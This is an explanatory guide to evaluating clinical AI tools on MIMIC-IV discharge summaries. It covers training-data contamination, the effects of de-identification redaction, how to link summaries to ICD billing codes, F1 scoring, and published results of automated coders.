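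MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and the MIMIC-IV summaries begin in 2008, so some intensive-care stays are in both. A developer could truthfully say that a model was not trained on MIMIC-IV even if it was trained on notes about some of the same patients in MIMIC-III. The two databases identify patients by different random numbers, so the overlap is not easy to remove.

### Why nobody can rule it out

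The companies behind the leading models do not publish their training data, and neither do most companies that let people download their models. The team can run a model locally to control where the summaries go, but it still can't find out what the model was trained on.

Even when evaluators know that a model was trained on MIMIC, they may not know which admissions it has seen. The developers of DiagGym, a publicly available model that simulates medical test results, trained it on MIMIC-IV but did not publish the list of admissions they used. Zhu and colleagues therefore could not tell which of their own test cases the model had already seen.

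Researchers can sometimes avoid contamination by testing a model on documents written after its training data ended. The MIMIC-IV summaries are so old that this method would work only for models that are now obsolete.

Researchers can prevent contamination from their own training by keeping test patients out of the training data, as Turtel and colleagues did. This does not show what data GPT-5, their outside comparison, was trained on. The two models had nearly equal Brier scores, which measure the error of probability forecasts (0.1453 for the trained model and 0.1457 for GPT-5; lower is better). If GPT-5 was trained on MIMIC-III, its score would overstate its forecasting ability. The same applies to the open model that the team started from.

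How much contamination matters depends on the task. The small team's tool lists medicines from a summary in its input, so having seen the patient's records in training would help it little. It would help far more if the task were to guess the diagnosis from the patient's complaint on arrival, or to write a hospital course that the testers had removed.

### What memorisation tests can show

The simplest way to test whether a model has seen a discharge summary is to give it the first half and ask it to continue. If it reproduces several sentences of unusual detail word for word, it has almost certainly seen the text. Stock phrases don't count, because clinicians reuse them in thousands of summaries. Failure to reproduce the text is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because a model can retain facts that it cannot recite, and developers may train it not to repeat documents.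 Testing a hosted model also means sending MIMIC text to the provider, which is subject to the same conditions as any other use.

With a local model, researchers can also measure the probability the model assigns to each word of a summary. A model tends to assign higher probability to text from its training data than to similar text it wasn't trained on. Similar text is hard to find, though, because notes from another hospital have different headings and abbreviations. A model may assign higher probability to MIMIC's notes just because its training data included a few examples of their layout.

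A third method is to change facts in a copy of a summary, for example by replacing levofloxacin with doxycycline throughout, and run the tool on it. If levofloxacin still appears in the tool's list of medicines, the tool did not get it from the altered summary. This test takes little work, but a tool that copies accurately will pass whether or not its model has seen the original.

Zhu and colleagues tried a fourth approach, comparing how DiagGym performed on cases it might have seen in training and on cases it had not. A model that had memorised its training patients should do better on them. The researchers measured how much DiagGym's simulated laboratory results revealed about the patient's diagnosis, as a percentage of what the real results revealed. This was 72% on their own cases, which may overlap with the training data, and 70% on 225 cases that DiagGym's developers had kept out of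 training.

This is mildly reassuring about one model. The 95% confidence intervals were 60–86% and 55–88%, wide enough that a ten-point difference could go undetected, and the two groups contained different patients, so the researchers call it a coarse check. It also concerned laboratory results, which a model could simulate without memorising them while still remembering passages of a discharge summary.

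### The withheld patients

The best comparison would be with unpublished summaries from the same hospital and years, and the MIMIC team may have them. In version 2.1, in November 2022, Johnson and colleagues removed 15,748 patients, with 23,093 admissions, to keep as a test set. They said that future releases would exclude these patients too.

Version 2.2, released two months after version 2.1, changed which patients were in the dataset. Its published totals still exactly match those of version 2.0 minus the patients, admissions and intensive-care stays removed in 2.1. A very different group of patients would be unlikely to match on all three counts, so either the change was small or the documentation kept the old figures.

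The withheld patients' tables were public in version 2.0, and anyone who downloaded that version may still have them. Their summaries are probably less exposed, because Johnson and colleagues published no MIMIC-IV notes before version 2.1 and applied the same inclusion rules to the notes as to the tables. However, patients in intensive care before 2013 may have notes in MIMIC-III, and any patients added to the test set only in version 2.2 may still have notes in the released files, which did not change between 2.1 and 2.2. Researchers can look for this second group by searching the notes for any subject_id missing from the version 2.2 *patients* table.

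Neither Johnson and colleagues' release notes nor MIMIC's change log describes any way for outsiders to have a model scored on the withheld patients. Developers should assume they cannot, unless the MIMIC team agrees to a private arrangement. PhysioNet already scores other people's software in an annual challenge, which in 2026 asks teams to predict cognitive impairment from sleep recordings. If the MIMIC team ran submitted models on the withheld summaries in a similar way, developers could get a score on text their models had probably never seen, and no patient data would leave the team's computers. This arrangement would still exclude tools that run only on their vendors' servers.

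## How de-identification changes the text

Even a model that was not trained on the MIMIC-IV discharge summaries reads an altered version of them. Before releasing the notes, Johnson and colleagues searched them for protected health information (PHI) with two detectors, a program of hand-written rules and a neural network. They put three underscores in place of each item that either detector flagged. They did the same to free text in the tables, such as comment fields. The underscores look the same whether they hide a surname, a date or a drug, so a reader has to guess from the sentence what is missing.

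### The two detectors

*Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) describes the program behind the rules, which was written for an earlier MIMIC database. The program looks up each word of a note in lists of the hospital's patients and staff, names from the US Census, and local towns and hospitals. It always removes names that have no other meaning. It removes a name that is also an English word or a medical term, such as Long, only if the context points to a person, for instance if the name follows "Dr." or "daughter". It then searches the patient's later notes for every name it has already found.

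The de-identification program finds numbers by their pattern. It treats seven digits written like a telephone number as a telephone number, unless they follow a medical term such as "tidal volume". It also removes information that the law lets a hospital keep, including doctors' names, years, ethnicity and holidays such as Thanksgiving, which could reveal a date.

The neural network comes from *Deidentification of free-text medical records using pre-trained bidirectional transformers* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and Pollard, 2020). It is trained on notes in which people have marked the identifiers, and it classifies each word using the words on both sides of it, so it can catch a misspelled name that is on no list. The researchers trained their main version on records from a 2014 competition, whose annotators had marked a 55-year-old's age, a nationality and various occupations as identifiers. If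 the MIMIC-IV version was trained on the same records, it removes these too.

The rule-based detector found 96.7% of identifiers in nursing notes from the Boston hospital, but only 74.9% of what it removed was an identifier. The neural network found 98.3% of identifiers in the competition records, and 98.9% of its removals were correct. If the two detectors erred independently, both would miss about one identifier in 1,700. In practice they probably miss some of the same odd spellings, which would make the combined miss rate higher.

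The team removes every word that either the rules or the network flags, so adding a detector can never increase the number of missed identifiers or reduce the number of harmless words removed. The rules removed about two harmless words per thousand and the network about one in two thousand, which would come to about four in a 1,500-word summary. But when Johnson and colleagues set the network more cautiously, to find 99.7% of identifiers, it removed 47 harmless words per thousand, or about 70 in a summary of the same length. They have not published the setting they used for MIMIC-IV.

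The invented passage below shows the kind of text that goes in.

```
Ms. Alvarez is a 71 year old retired welder who had a right hip
replacement on 3/13 with Dr. Long. She did well until 3/17, when
she had a fever of 102.1 and became confused. Her daughter Rosa
noticed it first. Neuro exam: PERL, MAE. Started on vancomycin,
to finish on 3/31. Follow up with Dr. Long at Milton Orthopedics
on 4/2.
```

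The redacted version might read like this.

```
Ms. ___ is a ___ year old retired ___ who had a right hip
replacement on ___ with Dr. ___. She did well until ___, when
she had a fever of 102.1 and became confused. Her daughter ___
noticed it first. Neuro exam: ___, ___. Started on vancomycin,
to finish on ___. Follow up with Dr. ___ at ___
on ___.
```

Most of the blanks hide identifiers, but the two in the neurological examination do not. "PERL, MAE" means that the pupils react to light and the patient moves all her limbs. Neamatullah and colleagues give the phrase as an example of text their program removes, because Perl and Mae could both be names.

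### What the checks measured

Johnson and colleagues report that their approach found 99.9% of the PHI in radiology reports. They cite the 2020 paper on the network, but none of its four test collections consists of radiology reports. The figure more likely comes from the hospital's chest X-ray dataset. According to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*, annotators read 2,238 of that dataset's reports and found eight words of PHI that the automated method had missed. Eight misses would be 0.1% if the reports contained about 8,000 words of PHI, or three or four each, which is plausible. But that dataset's method was rule-based, so the figure may not apply to the combined pipeline.

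Radiology reports are also an easier test than discharge summaries, which are longer and mention more people. The team reviewed discharge summaries manually and found no PHI, but they do not report how many they read, and human reviewers often miss PHI. When Neamatullah and colleagues asked clinicians to mark the PHI in nursing notes, individual clinicians found 81% of it on average, and the least thorough found 63%.

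Both checks count the identifiers left in the text but not the harmless words removed, and Johnson and colleagues have not published a figure for those removals in MIMIC-IV.

### Dates in the tables and in the notes

The tables still have dates, but not the real ones. According to *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, Johnson and colleagues shifted all of each patient's dates by a single random amount, and the dates now fall between 2100 and 2200. Suppose Ms. Alvarez was admitted on 12 March 2012, had her operation the next day and developed a fever on 17 March. A shift of 50,000 days would move her admission to 2 February 2149, her operation to 3 February and her fever to 7 February, so the fever would still come four days after the operation.

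The *patients* table also gives each patient an "anchor" year, the patient's age in that year, and the three-year range containing the real year. For Ms. Alvarez these could be 2149, 71 and 2011–2013. If she returned in 2154 by the shifted calendar, the visit really took place between 2016 and 2018. A researcher can't date it more closely. Because patients' dates are shifted by different amounts, a researcher also can't tell whether two patients were in the hospital in the same week. The table lists all patients over 89 as 91.

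The dates in MIMIC-IV notes are blank. Earlier MIMIC notes were easier to follow because Neamatullah and colleagues' program replaced each date with a shifted one that kept the day of the week and the season, so phrases like "last winter" still made sense.

A tester might ask an AI tool how many days after surgery Ms. Alvarez's fever started. In the hospital record, the tool would read 3/13 and 3/17 and answer four. The redacted summary is missing both dates, so a tool could work out the answer from the text only if the clinician had written something like "on postoperative day 4". Schwethelm and colleagues found that de-identification leaves relative expressions of time like this in the text.

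The tester could instead look for the answer in the MIMIC-IV tables. The billing codes for procedures have shifted dates, so the day of the operation is available. The fever is harder to find outside intensive care. The tester might use the first blood culture as a stand-in, but doctors sometimes order cultures hours after a fever starts, or when there is no fever. If the tester took the reference answer from the tables and gave the tool only the summary, the tool would get no credit for correctly replying that the summary doesn't contain the answer.

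### Harmless text that disappears

Schwethelm and colleagues report that redaction removed clinical terms from the summaries, in addition to damaging headings. They instructed the Gemini model to keep any blanks in the diagnoses, and their template for vital signs allows "redacted" as a value for blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen level. This suggests that redaction sometimes removes the very facts that a clinical test is about, though they don't say how often.

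De-identification rules often remove harmless numbers. About 38% of the harmless items that Neamatullah and colleagues' program removed from nursing notes were numbers, mostly physiological measurements. The words it most often removed by mistake included "will", "and" and "ADA" (American Diabetes Association). The researchers thought the notes remained readable, and pointed out that the measurements were available elsewhere in the database. That was a fair defence for an intensive-care database, but a blood pressure removed from a ward patient's summary in MIMIC-IV may not appear anywhere else in the data.

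The best estimate of how much clinical content de-identification tools destroy comes from *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025). They took 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, where each blank is labelled with the type of identifier removed, and filled the blanks with invented names, dates and other identifiers. They then ran several tools on these summaries, and a computer scientist and a physician examined 500 wrong removals by each of three tools.

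| Tool | Wrong removals that lost clinical facts (of 500) | Losses that physicians rated severe |
|---|---|---|
| Deidentify | 444 | 387 |
| ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 |
| Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 |

ClinicalBERT is the model most similar to the MIMIC-IV network, because both were trained on competition notes. It wrongly removed 16,532 words, or about eight per summary. If the sample of 500 is typical, about four of those eight carried clinical information. The MIMIC-IV summaries could have lost more, because the rules also remove some words wrongly, or less, because Johnson and colleagues customised their rules for the hospital. Losing four words in 1,500 will seldom change a list of diagnoses, but it matters if one of those words names the diagnosis.

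Aghakasiri and colleagues also checked 2,000 places where their tools disagreed with the original MIMIC-III redactions. The original process had removed an ordinary word in 90 of them and missed a real identifier in four, each time a single initial. Because they checked only disagreements, these counts don't give an error rate, but in most of the errors they found, the original process had removed too much.

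The MIMIC-IV team deliberately removed the Social History section, where a doctor would normally write that a patient lives alone on the third floor or worked for years with asbestos. Occupations mentioned elsewhere in the summary may also be removed if the network classifies them as identifiers. This makes MIMIC-IV a poor test of tools that plan a patient's return home or look for work-related disease.

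### Names that detectors miss more often

De-identification tools don't protect everyone equally well. Lim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Annotated MIMIC-IV discharge summaries for a study on deidentification of names*, took 100 summaries written between 2017 and 2019, before the public release of MIMIC-IV's notes, so that no tool could have learned from them. They marked the names by hand and replaced them with names from 16 sets, which differed by gender, race, popularity and the decade in which the names were popular. They then ran nine public and private de-identification methods on the resulting 16,000 notes.

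Most of the methods had statistically significant gaps between demographic groups. Results also varied with the type of note, whether the surrounding words revealed the person's gender, and whether the name had another meaning. For example, the rules in the MIMIC pipeline leave a surname like Long in place unless something nearby marks it as a name. Large language models are now common de-identification tools, and Pham, Kairouz and colleagues examine the question for them in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2026).

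The study doesn't show which names, if any, remain in the released MIMIC-IV summaries. The de-identification rules can use lists of the hospital's own patients, which should reduce the number of missed names, but a list doesn't help with misspellings or the names of visiting relatives. A few leftover names would hardly affect an AI tool's score but could harm the people named, so a hospital that prepares its own test notes with an off-the-shelf de-identification tool should check for them.

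### Which tasks the blanks affect

| Task | Effect of redaction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listing diagnoses, allergies and medicines | Small | Most of the relevant words remain |
| Putting events in order | Harder | Only relative phrases and the order of the sentences remain |
| Summarising without wrong names or dates | Easier | There are almost none to get wrong |
| Listing follow-up appointments | Mostly impossible | The clinician, clinic and date are blank, though "in two weeks" may survive |
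| Matching a document to the right patient | Impossible to test realistically | Random numbers link every document without error |
| Noticing another patient's data in a record | Mostly impossible | Names and birth dates can't conflict, though clinical facts still can |
| Keeping private details out of the output | Impossible | The identifiers are already gone |

The five-person team's tool mostly falls in the first row, but Ms. Alvarez's family doctor also needs to know when to stop the vancomycin. In the live summary, the tool could copy the stop date wrongly, and a test on MIMIC-IV would miss the error. In the redacted summary, it could invent a date to fill the blank, and the test would count an error that couldn't arise in the same way in a hospital. The team should decide before scoring to accept "end date not given" as correct, and should test date copying separately on notes that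 contain dates.

Two tools with the same MIMIC-IV score could therefore perform very differently in use. One might mix up two patients named Maria Santos on the same ward, or include a daughter's telephone number in a letter to an insurer. Neither tool could make these mistakes on the redacted summaries.

### Comparing redacted text with the original

No published study seems to have scored the same clinical AI tool on original discharge summaries and on their redacted copies, so the overall effect of redaction on scores is unknown. Outsiders can't run this comparison for MIMIC-IV because they don't have the originals.

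Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing how redacted text affects clinical models, in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*. They trained language models on redacted text and on a version with realistic invented details in place of the blanks. The resulting models beat earlier ones at finding identifiers, but that is little evidence of how well they would handle diagnoses or medicines. They also say that there has been little work on how redacted training text affects models.

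An indirect way to measure what de-identification removes is to have a program predict diagnosis codes from a note before and after, and see whether the codes change. Aghakasiri and colleagues compared this measure with human judgements of what the notes had lost and found a correlation of only 0.04 on their MIMIC-III notes. Losing a test result or a detail of the patient's history often doesn't change the codes, so unchanged codes are weak evidence that the text is intact.

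Some datasets use invented replacements instead of blanks. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes a de-identification program, notes that the 2014 competition records and MC-MED, an emergency care dataset, were released this way. The replacements have to be consistent, because if a program picks a new random name each time, a reader can no longer tell that two notes mention the same person.

Filling the blanks with invented details is harder in MIMIC-IV than in MIMIC-III, because MIMIC-IV's blanks don't show what type of item is missing. A language model could guess, but a wrong guess could put a date where a drug name belonged. The 100 summaries annotated by Lim and colleagues are a safer place to start, because a person has labeled each gap as a name, a date, a hospital or another type. The five-person team could make one copy with invented details and another with underscores, run its tool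 on both and compare the errors. A hundred notes would reveal only large differences, and the comparison wouldn't measure the effect of the MIMIC-IV pipeline's removal of harmless words.

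## Linking discharge summaries to billing codes, and how far the codes can serve as answers

Testing a clinical AI tool requires reference answers, and clinicians take weeks to write a thousand of them. In MIMIC-IV, nearly every stay with a discharge summary also has billing codes, which can be linked to the summary with a short query and can serve as some of those answers. The codes work well for finding cases and reasonably well for ranking tools. They are less reliable as a record of what was wrong with each patient, because hospitals produce them to get paid.

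### How a hospital assigns the codes

When a patient leaves a US hospital, a coder reads the signed notes from the stay and translates the diagnoses and procedures into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Coders specialise in the classification and are usually not clinicians. For the invented pneumonia patient in the earlier summary, the coder might enter J18.9 (pneumonia, organism unspecified), N17.9 (acute kidney failure), J43.9 (emphysema) and I10 (high blood pressure). Insurers base payments on the codes, and governments use them to analyse and plan health services, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Automated ICD Coding and Classification Systems* (Kaur, Ginige and Obst, 2021).

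Software then uses the codes to sort the stay into a diagnosis-related group, which sets an overall cost for the admission. Under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, some secondary diagnoses, such as acute kidney failure, move a stay into a better-paid group. A hospital can therefore lose money if its coder misses the kidney failure, but not if she misses a penicillin allergy, which does not change the group.

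Coders work quickly and under rules about what counts as evidence. Kaur and colleagues report that Australian guidelines expect a new coder to code five records an hour with 85% accuracy, and that coders in practice manage three or four. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, explain that a coder may not infer a diagnosis from a test result, so a creatinine of 1.9 is not coded as kidney injury unless a doctor wrote that diagnosis.

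Searle and colleagues add that coders are not allowed to code a diagnosis that a doctor calls "possible". US rules for hospital inpatients are looser, and coders report a diagnosis that is still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if it were confirmed. A pneumonia code in MIMIC-IV may therefore mean that doctors only suspected pneumonia.

### The query

The discharge summaries are in the *discharge* table of MIMIC-IV-Note, and the diagnosis codes are in the *diagnoses_icd* table of MIMIC-IV. Both tables include subject_id and hadm_id, the random numbers for the patient and the stay.

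```
SELECT n.hadm_id, d.seq_num, d.icd_version,
       d.icd_code, t.long_title
FROM discharge AS n
JOIN diagnoses_icd AS d
  ON  d.subject_id = n.subject_id
  AND d.hadm_id    = n.hadm_id
JOIN d_icd_diagnoses AS t
  ON  t.icd_code    = d.icd_code
  AND t.icd_version = d.icd_version
ORDER BY n.hadm_id, d.seq_num;
```

The first join attaches each stay's codes to its summary. The second looks up each code's title in a dictionary table. It has to match on the ICD version as well as the code, because MIMIC-IV contains both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes, and the same characters can mean different things in each. For example, E882 is a fall from a building in ICD-9 but lipomatosis, an overgrowth of fatty tissue, in ICD-10 (MIMIC-IV leaves out the decimal point in E88.2).

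The query returns one row per code, so a summary with 12 diagnoses takes up 12 rows. To get the procedures, the researcher runs the query again with *procedures_icd* and *d_icd_procedures*. Joining both code tables in a single query would pair every diagnosis with every procedure, so a stay with 12 diagnoses and three procedures would produce 36 rows. A spreadsheet that treats the codes as numbers will also drop the leading zero from 0389, the ICD-9 code for unspecified septicaemia, leaving 389, the category for hearing loss.

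Nguyen, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Mimic-IV-ICD*, linked the tables this way and obtained 331,669 admissions of 145,855 patients. This covers all but 125 of the 331,794 published summaries, so missing codes are not a practical problem.

| | ICD-9 | ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 209,359 | 122,317 |
| Codes per summary | 13.4 | 16.1 |
| Words per summary | 1,460 | 1,662 |
| Different codes in use | About 11,300 | 26,096 |

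Seven admissions have codes from both versions and count in both columns. The number of codes per summary includes procedures.

### Combining ICD-9 and ICD-10

US hospitals changed from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, so a code's version also shows whether the stay came before or after that date. ICD-10 is far more detailed. Kaur and colleagues report about 13,500 diagnosis codes in the US edition of ICD-9 and 70,000 in the US edition of ICD-10. The number of procedure codes rose from about 4,000 to 72,000.

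A researcher who wants to use all the summaries together has to convert one ICD version to the other. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026), for example, maps MIMIC-IV's ICD-9 diagnoses to ICD-10. Official conversion tables exist, but many codes have no exact equivalent. The ICD-9 code for a broken upper arm doesn't record which arm, while ICD-10 has separate codes for left and right, so the ICD-9 code has to be converted to the ICD-10 code for an unspecified side. A tool that reads "left humerus" in the summary and correctly answers with the left-side code would then be marked wrong.

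Converting codes from ICD-10 to ICD-9 also causes problems. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) discusses MDACE, a set of MIMIC-III stays that expert coders recoded in ICD-10 and whose codes were then mapped automatically to ICD-9. The mapped codes were distributed differently from the original MIMIC-III codes and included 40 that the usual MIMIC-III test doesn't cover.

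Researchers can avoid some of this by grouping codes into broader categories. Nguyen and colleagues keep the first three characters of every ICD-10 code and most ICD-9 diagnosis codes, four characters of ICD-9 codes that begin with E (external causes of injury), and two of ICD-9 procedure codes. This reduces the 25,230 codes in their ICD-10 training data to 2,220 categories. With grouping, a tool that picks the wrong kind of pneumonia can be marked correct, but the ICD-9 and ICD-10 categories still don't fully match. ICD-9 puts type 1 and type 2 diabetes in one category, 250, while ICD-10 puts type 1 in E10 and type 2 in E11.

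The simplest solution for a small team is to use only the summaries coded in ICD-10. There are 122,317 of them, they are the most recent, and customers' hospitals use ICD-10 today.

### Repeat patients, rare codes and the order of the list

The linked data contain more than two summaries per patient on average, and doctors often repeat the past medical history from one stay to the next. If a developer trains a model on a patient's 2016 summary and tests it on her 2018 summary, the model may correctly identify her emphysema because it saw the diagnosis in training. Nguyen and colleagues prevented this by keeping all of a patient's summaries in the same part of the data, with about 90% of patients for training, 3.33% for development and 6.67% for testing. They also published the hadm_ids in each part so that others could use the same split. The five-person team isn't training a model, but it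 should still exclude from the final test any patients whose notes it uses to refine its prompts.

Most codes are rare. Half of the ICD-10 codes in the linked data are attached to at most three summaries, and half of the ICD-9 codes to at most twelve. Only 626 of the 26,096 ICD-10 codes occur more than 500 times. Some codes appear only in the test set, so a program trained on the other summaries has no examples of them.

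Many researchers therefore restrict the task to the 50 most common codes, which makes it much easier. Nguyen and colleagues report a best ICD-10 micro-F1 score (defined below) of 74% for the top 50 codes and 57% for all codes. A vendor that advertises only a top-50 score hasn't shown that its tool can find less common codes.

The column *seq_num* numbers a stay's diagnoses, but Johnson and colleagues warn against relying on number 1 as the main reason for admission. They describe the order as approximate and say the billing department has few incentives to rank the diagnoses perfectly. A stay can have up to 39 diagnoses, and the difference between the ninth and the tenth probably means nothing. If a test depends on the main diagnosis, the list the doctor wrote at discharge is a better source. The tables that Schwethelm and colleagues extracted from the summaries keep that list's distinction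 between primary and secondary diagnoses.

### Scoring a list of codes

Two numbers describe how well a tool's list matches the billed codes. Precision is the share of the tool's codes that are on the bill. Recall is the share of the billed codes that the tool found. A tool could get perfect recall by listing every code in the book, or high precision by listing only the one it was surest of, so researchers combine the two in the F1 score:

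```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose the coder billed four codes for the pneumonia patient: pneumonia, kidney failure, emphysema and high blood pressure. The tool finds all but emphysema and adds a code for penicillin allergy. Three of the tool's four codes were billed, so its precision is 0.75. It found three of the four billed codes, so its recall is also 0.75, as is its F1.

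But the patient is allergic to penicillin. If the allergy is the only condition that the coder left out, the true list has five items. The tool found four of them and invented nothing, so precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. Scoring against the billing codes lowered the tool's F1 by 14 points because it treated the correctly identified allergy as an error.

With many summaries, there are several ways to average:

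- Micro-F1 pools the hits, misses and false alarms over all summaries and all codes before working out the score, so common codes dominate.
- Macro-F1 works out a score for each code and then averages the codes, so a code used three times counts as much as one used 30,000 times.
- Mean per-note F1 works out a score for each summary, as in the example above, and averages the summaries.

Micro-F1 and macro-F1 can differ widely. If a test has two codes, high blood pressure on 1,000 summaries and a rare metabolic disease on ten, a tool that finds every case of the first and none of the second has a micro-F1 of 0.995 and a macro-F1 of 0.5. *LearnActCoder* (2026) reports a mean per-note F1 of 41% on 500 MIMIC-IV summaries and notes that it can't be ranked with scores of other kinds.

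### What automated coders have scored

Researchers have mostly used the linked data to test programs that assign the codes automatically. The standard baseline is PLM-ICD, a 2022 classifier that takes a summary, gives each code in its list a probability and returns every code above a threshold.

In the first MIMIC-IV benchmarks, from 2023, Nguyen and colleagues reported its micro-F1 as 62.5% on ICD-9 codes and 57.0% on ICD-10 codes. *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV* (Edin, Junge and colleagues, 2023) reported 62.6% and 58.5%, according to the leaderboards *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 9* and *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 10*.

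For PLM-ICD on ICD-10 codes, Nguyen and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of 4.9%, and Edin and colleagues reported 21.1%. Their micro-F1 scores were almost equal, so the models can't differ that much. Edin and colleagues left out codes with fewer than ten examples. They also found that earlier work had miscalculated macro-F1, and that correcting it doubled the score. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, only 9,159 of the 26,096 ICD-10 codes occur in the test summaries. If the average counts the missing codes as zeros, even a perfect coder can't score more than about 35%.

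PLM-ICD rarely produces a complete and correct list of codes, despite its micro-F1 of 58.5%. Its exact match ratio on the ICD-10 leaderboard is 0.4%, which means it assigned every correct code and no extra ones in about one summary in 250.

Large language models have now caught up with PLM-ICD in some respects. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MIMIC-IV summaries and codes. With prompting alone, the best micro-F1 was 3%, but after training the larger model came within a point of PLM-ICD. In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, by Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 nearly matched PLM-ICD with only a short instruction and no training on MIMIC.

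In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined which codes each kind of system gets wrong. They chose 150 summaries so that rare, uncommon and common codes were all well represented. The systems they tested included CodeSeeker, in which a language model follows a fixed sequence of steps. It analyses the note, locates candidate codes, assigns codes and verifies them against the official guidelines.

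| ICD-10 test on MIMIC-IV | Measure | PLM-ICD | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all codes | Micro-F1 | 59.6 | 58.7 (Qwen3-4B, trained on MIMIC-IV) |
| Shing and colleagues, 300 summaries | Mean per-note F1 | 50.1 | 48.8 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Yock and colleagues, rare codes | Micro-F1 | 22.7 | 56.0 (CodeSeeker with Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Yock and colleagues, uncommon codes | Micro-F1 | 47.1 | 48.3 (same system) |
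| Yock and colleagues, common codes | Micro-F1 | 65.6 | 60.7 (same system) |

The language model's advantage on rare codes makes sense, because it can look up codes it has never seen on a MIMIC summary. It did poorly on injuries. The coding rules often require separate codes for the injury, its cause and the place where it happened, and on 153 summaries with such codes CodeSeeker's micro-F1 was between 1% and 3%. A version that used the same model but could search the reference books freely reached 28% to 36%. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so the language-model scores may be out of date.

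### Codes without text, and text without codes

Some of the remaining errors come from the codes used as answers. Coders read all the signed notes from a stay, including daily progress notes and operation reports. MIMIC-IV-Note has only discharge summaries and radiology reports, so some codes are based on documents the tool is never given. For this reason, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, consider MIMIC-IV unreliable as a benchmark. They used it only for training and tested on two smaller datasets with expert coding, including MDACE, in which the coders also marked the text that supports each code.

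Tools still scored low when tested against better answers. On MDACE, PLM-ICD had a micro-F1 of 54.8%, two systems built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had 46% and 40%, and Zhang and colleagues' own model had 57.2%. MDACE consists of intensive-care stays from the older MIMIC-III, so the comparison with MIMIC-IV is loose. But it suggests that unsupported codes only partly explain why tools score below 60%, and that the task itself is hard.

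Coders sometimes don't bill a condition that the doctor wrote down. Searle and colleagues looked for these omissions in MIMIC-III, using a program that recognises medical terms to pull diagnoses out of the discharge diagnosis section of 48,898 summaries and comparing them with the billed codes. For the ten most common codes, the number of apparently missing cases ranged from none to 35% of the number billed. High blood pressure was apparently missing 3,312 times, or 16% of the number billed. Longer lists of diagnoses tended to have more missing codes, which fits with coders being short of time.

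These figures are estimates. A medical informatics student and a qualified coder checked 1,580 of the apparent omissions and judged that the program was right about 88% of them. Some of these may still be harmless. When a patient has both high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease, the rules usually call for one combined code, so the ordinary code for high blood pressure is rightly absent. But the researchers searched only one section of each summary, and only for the 400 most common codes, so they will have missed other omissions. The figure for MIMIC-IV may differ, because its patients are less often in intensive care and many of its codes are ICD-10.

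Allergies are the clearest case in MIMIC-IV. Coders assign billing codes to almost none of the allergies in the summaries, so the tool in the worked example would lose points almost every time it reported one.

Schwethelm and colleagues compared doctors' own lists of discharge diagnoses with the billing codes for the same stays. The doctors listed 3.3 diagnoses on average and the coders 12.4. Only 45% of the doctors' diagnoses resembled the title of any code billed for that stay, even after the researchers expanded abbreviations and allowed loose matches. Much of the mismatch comes from wording, since a doctor may cover in one phrase what a coder records with several codes. The difference in length would still lower the score of the five-person team's tool. If the tool reproduced the doctor's list exactly, and each item matched one billed code, it would find only 27% of the codes and have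 an F1 of 0.42, even though a family doctor would probably find that list more useful than the codes.

### Two coders, two lists

A note can have several acceptable lists of codes, and even a perfectly careful coder produces only one of them. Shing and colleagues compared two teams that independently coded the same 110 outpatient notes. Of all the codes that either team chose, 73% were chosen by both. Auditors then reviewed every code and removed those that the note didn't support, about one in eight, but agreement rose only to 77%. For one note, the two teams had no codes in common. One had chosen "other constipation" and the other "unspecified constipation", one had added the patient's vaccination status and the other her quadriplegia, and the auditor accepted all four codes.

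An overlap of 73% corresponds to an F1 of about 0.84, so if one team's list were the reference answer, the other team of professionals would score about 84%. It therefore makes little sense to judge a tool against a score of 100%. Agreement on MIMIC-IV is probably lower, because its summaries have around 16 codes each and those notes had about two. Coders of Russian health records in *RuCCoD* (2025) agreed on only 50% of codes.

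Shing and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from coding habits, such as whether a hospital codes every old condition or only those treated during the visit. To test this, they had a language model describe the habits in each dataset and added the description to the coding instructions. F1 rose by 15 to 26 points on four sets of outpatient notes but fell from 48.8 to 46.1 on MIMIC-IV. They suspect that their scale of habits, designed for outpatient notes, doesn't fit a hospital that codes almost everything. Another explanation is that no instruction can help a model find codes whose evidence is in other notes.

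Payment is one likely source of coding habits. Shing and colleagues cite a 2020 study of private Medicare plans, which are paid according to the diagnoses they report. Patients in these plans had risk scores 6 to 16% higher than they would have had in the ordinary Medicare programme. Because the study covers insurance plans, it doesn't show how the Boston hospital codes its stays.

Nobody seems to have published an independent re-coding of MIMIC-IV's discharge summaries. The closest is RD-IV-10, a dataset introduced in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*. Its annotators received the summaries with the billed codes and marked the text that supports each code. Their annotations help a tester find billed codes with no support in the summary, but they are little help in finding codes the coder left out, because the annotators started from the coder's list.

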